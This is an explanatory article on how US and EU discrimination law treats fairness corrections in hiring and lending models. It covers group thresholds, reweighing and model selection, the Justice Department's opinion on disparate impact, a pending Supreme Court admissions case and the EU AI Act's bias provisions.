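**Group thresholds.** The lender in the running example reached an impact ratio of 0.80 by approving 80 people in group B who scored 0.35. It refused all 320 people in group A with the same score, and any of them could complain of being treated differently because of their group. In 1991, Congress forbade employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of job-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score probably counts as the result of such a test. Cruz and Hardt found group thresholds to be the most effective method, but they also carry the greatest legal risk for American employers.

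Federal agencies have withdrawn or narrowed some exceptions. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action let employers respond to actual or potential adverse impact with "goals and timetables" that took account of race or sex. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense. In lending, special purpose credit programs let lenders direct credit to groups with a documented disadvantage, but the CFPB's new rules ban certain types of these programs.

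**Group data used only in training.** The reductions method and reweighing can produce a model that gives the same score to any two applicants with the same features. An applicant's own group doesn't affect the decision, so no one is in the position of the 320 people above. But the developer has deliberately changed the formula to alter selection rates. Reweighing, for instance, gives a repaid loan more weight in group B than in group A. This could be seen as designing a fairer exam, which *Ricci* allows, or as rewriting the marking scheme until the right number of people from each group pass. The Supreme Court has not decided which comparison is better. This is partly why some lenders let engineers use group data to choose among finished models but not to train them.

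**Choosing among models that ignore group membership.** Suppose the lender trains several models without group data and only then compares their selection rates. Model 4, from the section on less discriminatory models, approves fewer people in group A and more in group B than the current model, with the same accuracy and profit. Some applicants in group A would receive a loan under the current model but not under Model 4, but Model 4 doesn't treat anyone with the same features better than them.

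This is the safest of the three approaches, particularly if the lender chooses the model before anyone applies. Replacing a model after applicants have seen their results would be closer to what New Haven did. The third step of a disparate impact claim also depends on such comparisons, because identifying a less discriminatory alternative requires measuring how each option affects each group.

### The constitutional argument

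Even the third approach is open to challenge under the Justice Department's argument. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the victims are the people whose group ends up with a smaller share. Someone could therefore object to the lender's choice of Model 4 if the lender chose it to raise group B's share.

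The opinion's wider argument runs as follows.

1. Nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group.
2. Employers who can be liable for disparities will avoid them by making decisions based on race, as New Haven did.
3. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not pressure employers to do so either.
4. Title VII is therefore constitutional only if disparate impact serves as a way to detect probable intent.

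The opinion derives three limits from this. The employer needs only a reasonable justification, the plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and any alternative must work just as well. If the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. Most less discriminatory models would fail this last requirement, because whether one model will predict as accurately as another is nearly always debatable when the test data are limited.

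The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that a court should presume to be job related, but Duke Power failed to justify these same requirements. The Office replies that the company's history of segregation pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it. In the 1991 amendments, Congress also stated that it meant to restore the meaning of business necessity from before *Wards Cove*, and it put the burden of justification on the employer. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to reversing that burden.

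The opinion also contains a conflict. It treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good, less discriminatory alternative as a sign of probable intent to discriminate. Yet an employer that adopts the alternative because it reduces a racial disparity seems to have the purpose that the Office calls discriminatory. One could resolve the conflict by distinguishing between removing a needless barrier and pursuing a particular racial balance, but a developer who picks the model with the smallest disparity is doing a little of both.

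Gail Heriot, a law professor whose 2020 article the Office cites repeatedly, objects on more practical grounds that if almost every job requirement is presumptively illegal, employers depend on the restraint of the agencies that enforce the law. Employers can defend a requirement by proving that it is valid, but this is difficult. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation in the 1978 guidelines for one kind of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. Heriot calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer.

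The complaint about paperwork is fair, especially for small firms. Whether almost every requirement has a disparate impact depends on how large a difference counts. In the pymetrics data, after correction for multiple tests, at most about a fifth of the positions tested had adverse impact against any of the four racial groups or either sex. But pymetrics had already tried to remove disparities from those models, so other employers' figures could be higher.

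In a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, also law professors, argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, that its text expressly includes the disparate impact standard, and that the Office offers no evidence that the standard forces employers to discriminate. New Haven is at least one employer that did discriminate. But Black and colleagues' interviews with lenders support Kim and Johnson's last point, since the lenders worked under disparate impact rules for decades and many would give up almost no accuracy to reduce a disparity.

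Kim and Johnson have the better argument about what the statute means, but the constitutional question is more open. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had only postponed deciding whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. In 2015 the Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone created liability. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The decision does not apply that limit to Title VII, but a Court that accepted it for voting might also accept it for employment.

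For now, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. An employer that relied on it and stopped checking its models could still lose a private lawsuit. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

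### The school admissions case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about race-neutral policies adopted for a racial purpose. In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, parents argue that a Maryland school district changed its admissions criteria for selective programs to admit fewer Asian American students. The criteria do not mention race. Appeals courts disagree about whether such a challenge requires proof of harm to the group as a whole or only to an individual student, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026).

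The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to hear the case, but only to decide whether the plaintiff must show that the targeted group suffered an "aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool" (Supreme Court docket, 2026).

Suppose the lender were a public agency and switched to Model 4 to help group B. Group A makes up half of the applicants, and its share of the loans would fall from 60 to 54 percent. Because that is still more than half, group A's applicants would have no constitutional claim if the Court requires a disparate impact relative to the applicant pool. If the Court does not require this, they could argue that the agency's purpose was discriminatory.

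The case concerns the Constitution, which binds public bodies, rather than Title VII. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could still affect how disparate impact works in employment. A ruling for the parents would make it riskier for public employers to choose a model because of its effect on racial groups, and private employers would probably become more cautious too.

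### European law

The European Union has not retreated in the same way. To justify a practice that would otherwise be indirect discrimination, an employer must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Whether the practice is necessary depends partly on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, so an employer that could have used an equally good model with a smaller disparity will struggle to show that it needed the one it chose. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

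European law also restricts corrections that use group membership. The racial equality directive lets member states adopt positive action, which includes measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. But in cases about women's employment, the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in 1995 (*Kalanke*), and in 1997 (*Marschall*) it accepted a preference that allowed for each candidate's circumstances. A separate threshold for each group applies automatically, so it resembles the preference that the Court rejected. Greater accuracy does not always justify using group membership either. In 2011 the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial data.

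The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted earlier that year postponed them for these uses to 2 December 2027.

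The Act also addresses the shortage of data on ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics. A provider may exceptionally process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

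This permission would let a provider calculate impact ratios by ethnic group, which many European companies cannot do now. Whether the provider may then set different thresholds for applicants from different groups remains a question for discrimination law.
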